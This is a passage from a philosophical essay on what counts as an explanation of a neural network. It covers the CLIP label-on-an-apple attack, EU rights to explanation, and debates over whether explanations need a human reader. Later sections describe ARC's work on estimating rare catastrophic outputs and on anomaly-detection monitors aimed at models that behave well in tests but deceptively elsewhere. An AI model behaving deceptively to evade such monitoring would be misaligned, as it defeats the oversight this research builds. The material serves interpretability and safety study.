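One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that size also matters, and that a model that needs five unlabelled parameters can fairly be called more interpretable than one that needs 5,000. This seems right. Even without labels, someone looking at the five-variable diagram can work out that the first variable affects the last only through the fourth. Almost nobody could do the same with the bank's 40,000 unlabelled units.

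The random labels and the choice of precision both support the idea that an explanation has to suit its interpreter, but they give less reason to think that the interpreter has to be human. A program that checks the bank's network also needs a question and a standard of precision, and it might test whether a unit tracks income without using the word "income". Ayonrinde and Jaburi specify a human interpreter because researchers want to make interpretations for humans. The requirement therefore seems to rest on what people need explanations for.

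### A paper label on an apple

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to predict which text appeared with which image on the internet. Kästner and Crook describe how easily people could fool it by sticking a handwritten or printed word on an object. For example, CLIP classified an apple with a label reading "phone" as a phone.

Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this weakness in advance. A method that highlights the important parts of an image might correctly pick out the paper label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the apple. Goh and colleagues (2021) found units inside the model that respond both to images of a thing and to written text. Once people knew about these units, they could easily explain the mistake and predict what CLIP would do with other labelled objects.

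Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a model similar to CLIP scanning for weapons at an airport. Someone who knows that the scanner confuses words with objects can foresee that a passenger might put a misleading label on a gun, even if no one has tested that exact trick. They may not know what to guard against if they know only that the scanner sometimes fails.

The example makes a good case for explanations in terms that carry over to new situations, but it does not show that only a person could use one. Another AI system might draw the same conclusion and warn the airport. People may still have other reasons for wanting a human in charge. Kästner and Crook point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The overseer must "properly understand" the system's capacities and limitations and be able to intervene. An explanation that only a program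 could read would not be enough to meet this requirement.

### The legal right to an explanation

Giving a customer the bank's multi-gigabyte file would conflict with the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerns the right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, but the score it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

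An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given her enough information, and a second court had to work out what the agency should disclose. The second court appointed an expert, who proposed a minimum that included her data, the mathematical formula behind the score, and the value she had received for each factor. The court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the regulation requires.

The EU Court of Justice held that a company cannot meet its duty to explain a decision merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. For a neural network, these would correspond roughly to the weights and the computational trace. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", using relevant information that the person affected can understand, however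 complex the system is. In effect, the Court requires the explanation to be true and selective as well as understandable.

The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the Court compared this phrase across languages. The Dutch version refers to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the English word "meaningful" can suggest intelligible as well as valuable. The Court treated these senses as complementary. It also reasoned that the right to this information serves people's rights to express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which would not fully protect them if they could not understand the reasons for the decision.

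The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This answers a what-if question, but van der Waa's experiment suggests that such answers may not help people much in predicting other cases. Whether that matters depends on why she wants an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, distinguishes several reasons for wanting explanations of automated decisions. A customer who learns that a longer loan history would have changed the result can act on this, which protects her autonomy. To judge whether the decision was fair, she would also need to know whether the bank applies the same criteria to everyone. Other people may want to know whether the system harms society more widely.

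Taylor holds that an explanation must be understandable to its audience to serve any of these purposes. But she argues that the right explanations may be difficult or impossible to extract from opaque systems, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. For example, an auditor could find some kinds of unfairness by comparing refusal rates for different groups, without explaining how the network works. So the need for an explanation that people can understand is clearest when a particular person has to respond to a particular decision.

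The European Union's AI Act also gives some people affected by an AI-based decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in one of the Act's annexes. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes credit scoring among them.

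It is less clear when people can use this right. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for Article 86, so the article appears to apply already. But the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, and it is uncertain how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

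Neither law settles what scientists should count as an explanation. A court can require a company to give people information they can understand and still accept that a researcher's much more technical account also explains the decision.

### Which human has to understand

The Court had in mind a customer with no technical training, while the people who diagnosed CLIP's mistake were specialists. This difference raises an objection to requiring human understanding. If an engineer can understand an account but the customer can't, the account seems both to be and not to be an explanation.

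Standards of intelligibility also change over time. Páez quotes de Regt's observation that in the seventeenth century people generally accepted only a mechanics of direct contact as intelligible. Newton's theory of gravitation, in which the Sun and planets attract one another across empty space, was so successful that by the eighteenth century action at a distance had become the model of intelligibility. The theory presumably explained the planets' orbits even before most people found it intelligible.

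A defender can reply that a standard may vary between people without being arbitrary. The safe dose of a drug depends on the patient, but doctors can still determine it. Similarly, researchers can test whether a given group of people can use an explanation to answer new questions. The claim that explanations must be understandable is incomplete until someone specifies who must understand them.

If an explanation is meant to let people contest a decision, the people affected must be able to understand it, perhaps with some help. Requiring this of every explanation would be far too strict, because it would rule out most explanations in modern physics. The requirement can also make explanations less accurate. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, calls an explanation interpretable if the subject of a decision can understand it, often through everyday talk of beliefs and desires.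 Zerilli accepts that such explanations of neural networks are often incomplete and sometimes misrepresent how the network computes its predictions, but argues that they can still be good enough for judging whether a decision is justified.

Experts can be expected to cope with more detail, but it matters whether they must take it in all at once or can do so in parts. Zerilli calls a system fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, and intelligible, in a narrower sense than de Regt's, if a person can inspect it piece by piece. A long list of rules can be intelligible without being fathomable. Zerilli thinks deep networks are neither, even though each is a "mathematical glass box" whose operations are all open to view. Requiring every explanation to be fathomable would probably exclude much ordinary science, so piece-by-piece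 understanding seems more reasonable to require.

The reader could also be a whole research community. Thompson notes that people sometimes say a scientific field understands something. Perhaps no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but a team of engineers can together answer questions about all of it. Thompson also warns against assuming that a theory one group of scientists finds unintelligible will always be so. He thinks deep networks are already becoming more intelligible as researchers develop better tools and clearer questions.

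This suggests that the requirement is most defensible if it means that trained people, working together, could learn to use the explanation. This version answers the objection about Newton, whose theory met the standard before most people accepted it. It also allows for circuits too large for one researcher to master.

The requirement excludes fewer explanations as people receive more help. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test, someone with only the inventory and a computer to rerun the network might already seem to understand it. To avoid this result, a defender of the requirement has to insist that people do a substantial part of the reasoning themselves.

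No sharp line separates software that helps people reason from software that replaces their reasoning. Software might sort the 40,000 units into a few dozen groups and label each one, leaving researchers to work out how the groups interact. If the groups and labels were accurate, the researchers could understand why the bank refused the loan. But if the software produced every answer and the researchers only read them out, they would not understand the decision, even if every answer was correct.

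## The case that explanation does not depend on any reader

Some philosophers would say that software has explained the bank's decision if its answers are correct, even if nobody can follow them. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) defend a view of this kind in *What is Interpretability?*, arguing that people can already explain neural networks and that the difficulty is in understanding the explanations.

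Erasmus and colleagues are mainly concerned with medicine, where many people believe that the most accurate AI systems are the hardest to explain. If doctors also need an explanation to judge whether a system is trustworthy, then the more accurate a system is, the less able they are to judge it. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, since accuracy should count in a system's favour. They reject the assumption that complex systems are harder to explain. Their alternative, the indefeasibility thesis, is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable.

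The thesis allows that added complexity can make an explanation worse, or even bad. It says only that the result is still an explanation.

### Four accounts of explanation

Erasmus and colleagues test the thesis against four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. On each account, some process connects what does the explaining to what is explained, and they argue that complexity does not disrupt this process.

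In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the deductive-nomological account, on which an explanation is a sound deductive argument that needs at least one law of nature, or lawlike statement, among its premises. For example, magnets attract ferrous metals, and someone has brought a magnet close to a steel bearing, so the bearing moves.

An explanation of the small network's output can take the same form, if its formulas count as lawlike. Suppose both inputs are on and someone asks why the output is 0:

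1. For all inputs, p = max(0, a + b).
2. For all inputs, q = max(0, a + b − 1).
3. For all inputs, y = p − 2q.
4. On this run, a = 1 and b = 1.
5. So p = 2 and q = 1.
6. So y = 2 − 2 = 0.

Someone could make this explanation more complex by replacing the third premise with two others, r = 2q and y = p − r. Together these entail the original premise, so the conclusion still follows. A million such replacements would make the argument unreadable, but it would still be valid. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that it would still be an explanation.

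Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. In a clinic, it chose the same category as experts, out of four, 90% of the time. To explain why it classified one image as dense, they would list every weight and connection, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The classification follows deductively from this list.

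The inductive-statistical account covers explanations that make an outcome probable rather than certain. A mutation in the gene BRCA1 makes breast cancer more likely, so it can help explain why a patient has the disease. Further facts may raise or lower the probability, but Erasmus and colleagues say the reasoning is still inductive and so still explains. This seems to be the weakest of their four arguments, because Hempel required the probability to be high, and new facts could make it too low. Erasmus and colleagues also use this account to explain something different, the mammogram network's general accuracy, by citing its training procedure and data.

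The other two accounts are causal. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed the first, the causal-mechanical account, in 1984. On this account, people explain an event by citing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. For example, two sound waves can cancel out because one is the inverse of the other. The new mechanists explain a phenomenon by identifying the entities and activities that regularly produce it, such as the ribosomes and RNA that make proteins. In the mammogram network, the nodes would be entities and the signalling between them an activity. A description with more nodes is harder to follow, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that "complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less".

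They leave out Woodward's interventionism because they think it has a pragmatic element, since it requires explanations that are deeper or more satisfying than those of the older accounts. But its basic conditions don't limit the number of variables, so the thesis seems to hold for it too.

### Objections to the thesis

In reply, Páez calls the claim that opaque networks are scientifically explainable "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown. Páez thinks it is false if it means that people can always truthfully describe what produced the output. One reason is that Hempel required laws to be general, while a list of weights describes a single custom-made object. Another is that a network is mathematical, so talk of causal processes inside it is only an analogy.

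The point about causes applies to a network treated as an abstract function, but a running network is a physical process, and holding q at 0 changes what the computer outputs. The point about laws is stronger, because the formula for p covers every input but only for one network, and Hempel did not want laws to refer to particular objects. The deductive-nomological account may therefore be a poor fit for networks. Woodward's account requires only a relationship that continues to hold under some interventions, and Páez agrees that this account would have been a more natural choice.

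Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the thesis for all four accounts but argues that it fails on a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. Kitcher holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws do for planets, projectiles and tides. The mammogram network needs a huge number of premises, one for each weight, and its conclusions concern only images of breast tissue. On this account, then, complexity does make something less explanatory.

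Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that "unimpressive explanations are still explanations". A derivation that unifies little may add little to scientific understanding, but they still count it as an explanation. They also argue that research on networks does unify, since engineers can use the mammogram network's basic design to sort images into over 1,000 other categories. Whether the reply works depends on how strictly one reads Kitcher. On a strict reading, only derivations in the most unifying set count as explanations, so complexity can disqualify a derivation.

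Even if Prasetya is right, explanation would not depend on a reader. The number of premises and the range of conclusions are features of a theory, not of the people who study it. Prasetya notes that the Schrödinger equation takes more mathematics to understand than Newton's law of gravitation, but that on Kitcher's account this difficulty doesn't count against the equation. So one can reject the indefeasibility thesis and still deny that humans must be able to understand an explanation.

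### Interpretation as a separate step

Erasmus and colleagues agree that people often need more than a list of weights. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand, and whether that succeeds depends on the person.

They use this distinction to answer philosophers who say that an account nobody understands is not an explanation. Like Strevens, they hold that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it, but they deny it follows that having an explanation requires understanding the phenomenon.

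Some interpretations are local, meaning they cover fewer cases than the original explanation. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input. The function h(x) = |x| explains all its outputs, but someone who cares only about positive inputs can use f(x) = x, which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs. Other interpretations keep the same premises and conclusion but connect them in fewer steps, as a mathematician might look for a simpler version of a proof that relied on a computer. An interpreter can also restate the explanation in an equivalent but more familiar form. This can help because people may understand only one of two equivalent statements, as when the other is in a language they don't know.

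Interpretation by approximation is harder to fit into the theory. Researchers can approximate a network with a surrogate model such as a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests. They can make the tree match the network as closely as they like, but trees that closely match useful networks tend to be very large. A small tree is easier to follow but sometimes gives a different output from the network. Erasmus and colleagues say that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, so by their own standard a small tree seems not to explain why the network produced a given output. They could reply that it explains the network's approximate behaviour, but this would be little help to a loan applicant close to the cut-off, where the tree and the network may disagree.

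The distinction could still help people write better rules. Erasmus and colleagues recommend demanding interpretability instead of explanations, which in their sense would include the bank's file. An explanation is interpretable if someone can convert it into one that a particular user understands better.

### Explanations as facts in the world

The ontic conception, which Salmon defends in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, is a more radical way to make explanation independent of any reader. It holds that explaining an event means fitting it into patterns that exist in the objective world. Salmon contrasts this with epistemic conceptions, such as Hempel's idea that an explanation shows why people should have expected the event. The two conceptions differ on improbable events. A uranium-238 atom lasts 6.5 billion years on average, so nobody should expect one to decay at a given moment. If one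 does, the decay still fits a law that gives its probability, and on the ontic conception, fitting that law explains the decay.

The philosopher Carl Craver takes the ontic conception further. In a passage that Erasmus and colleagues quote, he writes that there is "no question of explanations being 'right' or 'wrong'", because "they just are". On this view the mechanism itself is the explanation, and scientists' texts and diagrams only describe it. The philosopher William Bechtel disagrees, and Illari (2013) describes their dispute as one between ontic and epistemic views of mechanistic explanation.

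Craver's view would make the indefeasibility thesis true at once, since any network that exists would come with its explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reject this strong form because it makes the argument irrelevant to people who ask for explainable AI, who already have the network and want an account of it. Erasmus and colleagues instead use "explanation" for the texts that researchers produce. They keep Craver's idea that a text is an explanation because it is accurate about the world, not because of its effect on a reader. This seems the better choice, because only texts can be more or less accurate, and people need a way to choose between competing accounts of a network.

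Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, connects facts and texts through what he calls an ideal text. For a chance event, that text would contain the relevant laws, their derivation from deeper theory and the particular facts of the case. Scientists rarely write out anything so complete, but a statement still conveys explanatory information to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about what the ideal text contains.

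For example, someone might say that a Geiger counter is clicking because a nearby rock contains uranium. This reveals one central feature of the ideal text but leaves out how uranium decays and how the counter works. Railton puts explanations on a continuum and places this one fairly low. He places an explanation of why a milkweed plant survived a herbicide higher. The explanation is that the spray cut the plant's chance of lasting 24 hours from 0.9999 to 0.05, and the plant survived by luck. This gives an exact probability as well as an important factor. The example also shows that Railton does not require high probability, as Hempel does, so he avoids the difficulty with the inductive-statistical account.

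*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) reports that Salmon thought Railton's ideas could supply the objective relevance missing from purely pragmatic accounts of explanation. An audience can choose which part of Railton's ideal explanatory text to ask about, but not what the text contains.

Railton's definition of explanatory information does include a reader, someone who knows the concepts of the ideal text but not the text itself, and who can use a statement to answer questions about that text. The definition doesn't seem to require this reader to be human. A program could use the list of 40,000 units to answer many questions about why the bank refused the loan, so the list is highly informative by Railton's measure. Railton separates this measure from other virtues an explanation may have, such as being easy to translate into modern Greek.

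### Whether the complete inventory counts

The thesis concerns adding complexity to something that already explains, so it does not turn every inventory into an explanation. The frog's genome, for example, never explained the jump to the left. But a computational trace entails the network's output, so it counts as a deductive-nomological explanation if the formulas count as laws. Erasmus and colleagues accept that their view admits many bad explanations.

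Irrelevant detail is a more serious problem. In a well-known example, someone explains why salt dissolved and adds that a magician had hexed it. Erasmus and colleagues say that this addition makes the explanation much worse, but that it is still an explanation. They also say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way.

Part of the derivation is irrelevant, though. When only input a is on, the small network's p is 1, its q is 0, and its output is 1. The derivation includes the weight of −2, but a weight of −5 or 100 would have given the same output, because the network multiplies the weight by q, which is 0. The weight is therefore as irrelevant as the hex to why switching a on changed the output from 0 to 1. It is relevant to what would have happened if b had been on too. The deduction is valid in either case, so we can't tell from validity alone which parts matter.

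Craver and David Kaplan offer a stricter standard, which came out of a dispute about Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. The model included channels in the cell membrane but left out the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver called it a "mechanism sketch" for this reason, and critics objected that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation. Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that adding detail improves an explanation only if the detail is relevant. By their definition, a complete explanation of why one thing happened rather than another includes all the factors relevant to that difference, and no others.

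By this standard, the trace contains too much to be an ideal for shorter explanations, and removing the idle weights would bring it closer to being complete. The standard therefore excludes irrelevant details, but it does so regardless of what a reader can follow, so the list of 40,000 units might meet it exactly.

If so, a list of the dozen most influential units would be easier to use but less complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave details out. On this view, human limits can justify giving a shorter account, but they don't make it a better explanation.

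### Whether anyone can state the relevant causes

In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Erasmus and colleagues. Grimsley argues that causal explanations of deep networks fail because the networks have too many interconnected nodes for people to work out how changing some of them would affect the output. Grimsley adds that surgical intervention on a node is probably impossible, because nobody can disentangle its value from those of the other nodes.

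Grimsley's main example is attention, a component that gives more weight to some parts of the input than to others. Researchers had often treated the heavily weighted parts as an explanation of the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on a network that judged whether film reviews were positive. They shifted attention weight from words such as "waste" to words such as "was", and the network gave the same score. Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted many of the highest-weighted attention nodes, also without changing the output. Grimsley agrees that attention does not explain the output, but objects that these experiments did not hold the rest of the network fixed, and doubts that anyone could do so.

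This doubt seems mistaken. A program can set one activation and hold any others at chosen values, just as someone can hold q at 0 while leaving p alone. Changing a node may also change later nodes, but an intervention on a cause is supposed to affect whatever depends on it. In practice, there may be too many combinations to test for researchers to find the whole pattern of dependence, but that doesn't show that there is no pattern. Erasmus and colleagues would probably say that Grimsley has given a reason why people can't understand the explanation, not why it fails.

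Grimsley's argument still creates a difficulty for Craver and Kaplan, who treat explanations as texts. If neither people nor programs could pick out the relevant relations, nobody could write a text that met their standard, even if the facts were definite.

Grimsley sees more promise in non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones, but admits that these have problems too. An explanation of how a network tells strawberries from bananas has to include something about the fruit as well as the network's arithmetic.

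### Which disagreements are only about words

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, seems to contradict Erasmus and colleagues directly. Räz says citing the entire history behind a model's output is not an explanation, because that history is too large for anyone to grasp. For Räz, an explanation must be grounded in facts, but people must also be able to grasp it in principle, perhaps after scientific training.

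Räz could agree with Erasmus and colleagues about everything in the mammogram case: the weights and the image entail the classification, no doctor or engineer can follow the full derivation, and researchers should look for an account that people can follow. Erasmus and colleagues call this search interpretation, and Räz would call it a search for an explanation. If both sides spoke only of "true derivations" and "true accounts that people can grasp", they would have little left to argue about. The philosopher Sheredos recommends clearing away such merely verbal disputes so that philosophers can discuss what makes explaining successful.

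Even if everyone used the same vocabulary, they would still disagree about some things, such as how much falsehood to accept in exchange for understanding. Páez accepts some in surrogate models, and Räz thinks that explanations usually need a degree of deliberate distortion. Grimsley rejects explanations that are merely satisfying. In one experiment Grimsley describes, researchers recorded people's reasons for their moves in the video game *Frogger* and trained a second network to give similar reasons for the moves of a network that played the game. The results sounded human, but they did not describe what the playing network had computed, so Grimsley denies that they were explanations. A small decision tree is better, because it at least imitates the network it is supposed to explain. How much error is acceptable probably depends on what people will use the tree for, rather than on how "explanation"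 is defined.

Craver and Kaplan's dispute with their critics is also substantive. Suppose 30 of the 40,000 units account for nearly all the difference between refusal and approval, and the rest each contribute a tiny amount. On Craver and Kaplan's view, an account of only the 30 is more convenient than an account of all 40,000 but explains less. Their critics could say that the short account explains the decision better, because including the tiny contributions hides the pattern that matters. People with limited time would use the short account whichever side is right, but it would be the better choice for a program with plenty of memory only if the critics are right.

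## The case for explanations only machines can read

Researchers often want an explanation of a network for a practical purpose, such as working out how often the network will fail. If a program can do that with an explanation nobody can follow, it is hard to see what a human reader would add. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, has built its research programme on this idea. ARC's *Competing with sampling* predicts that neural networks will generally contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. An explanation might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. ARC would write it in a formal language and give it to an algorithm.

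### Estimating without sampling

Suppose developers have a program that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and they want to know how likely a catastrophic output is. They could estimate this by sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophic outputs. But if the true probability is one in a billion, a million runs will almost certainly include none, so the developers can't tell this model from one that is a hundred times safer.

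ARC wants to deduce the probability from the model's structure instead. In its example, an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition's probability separately would take only about three million in total.

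ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Its typical step is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. The small network shows how it works. Suppose each input is on half the time, and someone wants the average output:

1. The sum a + b is never negative, so p always equals a + b, and its average is ½ + ½ = 1.
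2. Unit q is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Nothing is known to connect the inputs, so the probability that both are on is presumably ½ × ½ = ¼, which is also the average of q.
3. Since y = p − 2q, the average output is 1 − 2 × ¼ = ½.

This is correct if all four rows of the table are equally likely. But if b is always a copy of a, both inputs are on together half the time, the average of q is ½, and the average output is 0. The argument fails because it leaves out a fact about the inputs, and adding the line "b always equals a" would fix it. ARC conjectures that whenever a heuristic argument gives the wrong answer, some structure accounts for the error, and that an explanation can include this structure.

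ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, although Michael Winer of ARC admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that it has no clear definition of the word. The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 bits of input, a rough argument suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all of 100 test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would keep the estimate of 0 for the million or so untested inputs.

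This seems perverse if the network does always output 1. ARC replies that such a network would have a short explanation, and that the estimator would give the right answer once it had that explanation. The caution makes more sense for a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, the kind ARC worries about most.

ARC has turned this idea into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. If a network's outputs have variance V, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in about the same computing time, given an explanation roughly no longer than the network's list of parameters. An explanation could meet this standard just by including the average output, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

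### Leaving things out for a program

A machine-readable explanation doesn't have to be exhaustive. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits, so a full table of its behaviour would have about 10³⁰ rows. Only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. A good explanation would include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. It would leave out the 49%, because there is no further reason for that number and the estimator can find it by trying the 1,024 combinations.

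Like an inventory, an ARC explanation stays the same whatever the question. The earlier argument against inventories implies that the explanation alone would not answer any particular question. The estimator has to pick out the parts that matter to each question, so it does some of the explaining.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, comes with a way to measure whether an explanation leaves out enough, which ARC calls surprise accounting. The method adds one bit for each check that could have gone either way, then adds any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights.

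One of these networks has ten parameters. It receives two numbers and has to give the position of the second largest, which is the smaller one. It gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. The network's preference for one position over the other follows a different linear formula in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, it is wrong only in a thin sliver, because two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. Based on the geometry of the regions, the sliver contains about 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured error rate.

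The explanation uses 14 bits for checks on the parameters, 4 for the four easy regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation done in training. But going through the regions one by one would not work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon need more bits than the network's own weights. Surprise accounting therefore penalises brute-force lists even when the reader is a program.

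ARC's researchers think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters too. They have not explained one with 432 parameters, which finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units compute, but most of the others have too many strong connections for the same approach. The trained networks that ARC has explained best therefore have explanations people can read, and the claim that larger networks need explanations people can't read is still a prediction.

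### Results on random networks

The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each unit receives the outputs of every unit in the previous layer. The method starts with statistics that describe the inputs and calculates how each layer in turn changes those statistics, until it reaches the output.

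The statistics are called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the values depart from a bell-shaped distribution. The method ignores cumulants above a chosen order, which was at most four in the experiments. This works because the higher-order terms usually matter little in a wide random network.

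For the same amount of computation in networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues gave one version of the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its typical error was less than 30% of the true probability. Sampling with that many samples does worse on such events than guessing zero.

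However, these random networks have not learned anything. ARC points out that the estimator needs no separate explanation for a random network because the weights are enough. The results show that an estimator can use a network's structure, but they don't test whether anyone can find the explanations trained networks would need.

The evidence on trained networks is weaker. In earlier experiments on transformers, the type of network behind language models, researchers estimated the probability of rare outputs from models with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, reports that methods that used the models' internals did better than simple sampling but worse than the best methods that didn't use them. In 2025, ARC also reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the second layer.

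ARC hopes to find explanations with a second algorithm that follows a network's training and builds up the explanation as structure appears in the weights. This would take about as much compute as the training itself. Winer's reason for not waiting until training has finished is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone could hide a network's workings this way, only a record of how the weights developed would help. But Winer says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation an estimator can use.

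In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director describes its programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director considers less than 50% likely. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

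### Flagging behaviour that the explanation does not cover

Another proposed use is detecting when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. In an example from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that contains a diamond. Normally the camera keeps showing the diamond because the diamond stays in place. If a thief put a photograph in front of the lens, the model might predict the same picture for a different reason.

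A program could detect a change of this kind in the small network. Suppose at most one input was ever on during training. An explanation of the network's behaviour in training would be that q stays at 0, so the output equals the number of inputs that are on. If both inputs are later on, the output is 0, the same as when neither is on, but q is now 1, which contradicts the explanation. A monitor could flag this run without anyone knowing what q represents.

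Almost every input to a large network is new in some respect, so a monitor that flagged every difference would flag almost every input. It would need to distinguish a change in the reason for an output from a harmless variation, and nobody has defined that distinction precisely. Winer says that nobody has turned the hope for such a monitor into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Of the proposed uses of machine-readable explanations, this kind of monitoring would help most against a deceptive model, but it is also the least developed.

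### Compact proofs

ARC's estimates can be wrong. A stricter approach turns an explanation into a proof that a program can check. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that had learned to output the largest of K numbers. They wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy.

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. If each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16,777,216 sequences to check. This gives the model's exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

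Someone who understands the model can write a much shorter proof. Roughly, the model's attention component gives the most weight to the largest number, and another part copies that number to the output. The proof could check that the attention component gives more weight to the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, and that each of the 64 numbers is copied correctly. But it would usually guarantee a lower accuracy, because it must use the worst case for anything left unchecked.

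This gives two ways to grade an explanation without asking whether a person finds it clear. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, and a more faithful one should allow a tighter bound, meaning a guaranteed accuracy closer to the model's real accuracy. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence for the link between better explanations and shorter proofs, and could use the tightness of the bound to compare explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method can evaluate any causal explanation of a mechanism, however researchers found the explanation. A program could therefore grade an explanation written by another program.

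The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. A trained model follows its mechanism only approximately, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose 100 deviations each move the score of the right answer up or down by 0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them lowering the score, by a total of 1. If their directions are independent, the total will typically be only about 0.1. A model whose right answer leads by 0.5 would then almost never make a mistake, but the proof could not rule out a mistake.

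Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about the typical case, which is close to what ARC is trying to do. These heuristic guarantees are not certain, because the deviations may not be independent.

These were one-layer models with a toy task. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two later papers that use the method, one of them led by Jaburi. Because people supplied the understanding in the original experiments, compact proofs have shown that a program can use and grade an explanation, but not yet that it can use one people could never understand.

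### AI systems as authors and readers

A proof checker follows fixed rules, but a language model can also read explanations in ordinary language and write its own. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE, in which AI agents look for unexpected behaviour in language models and explain it by editing the prompt. For example, if deleting a sentence about the user's job changed a model's advice, that sentence would help explain the advice.

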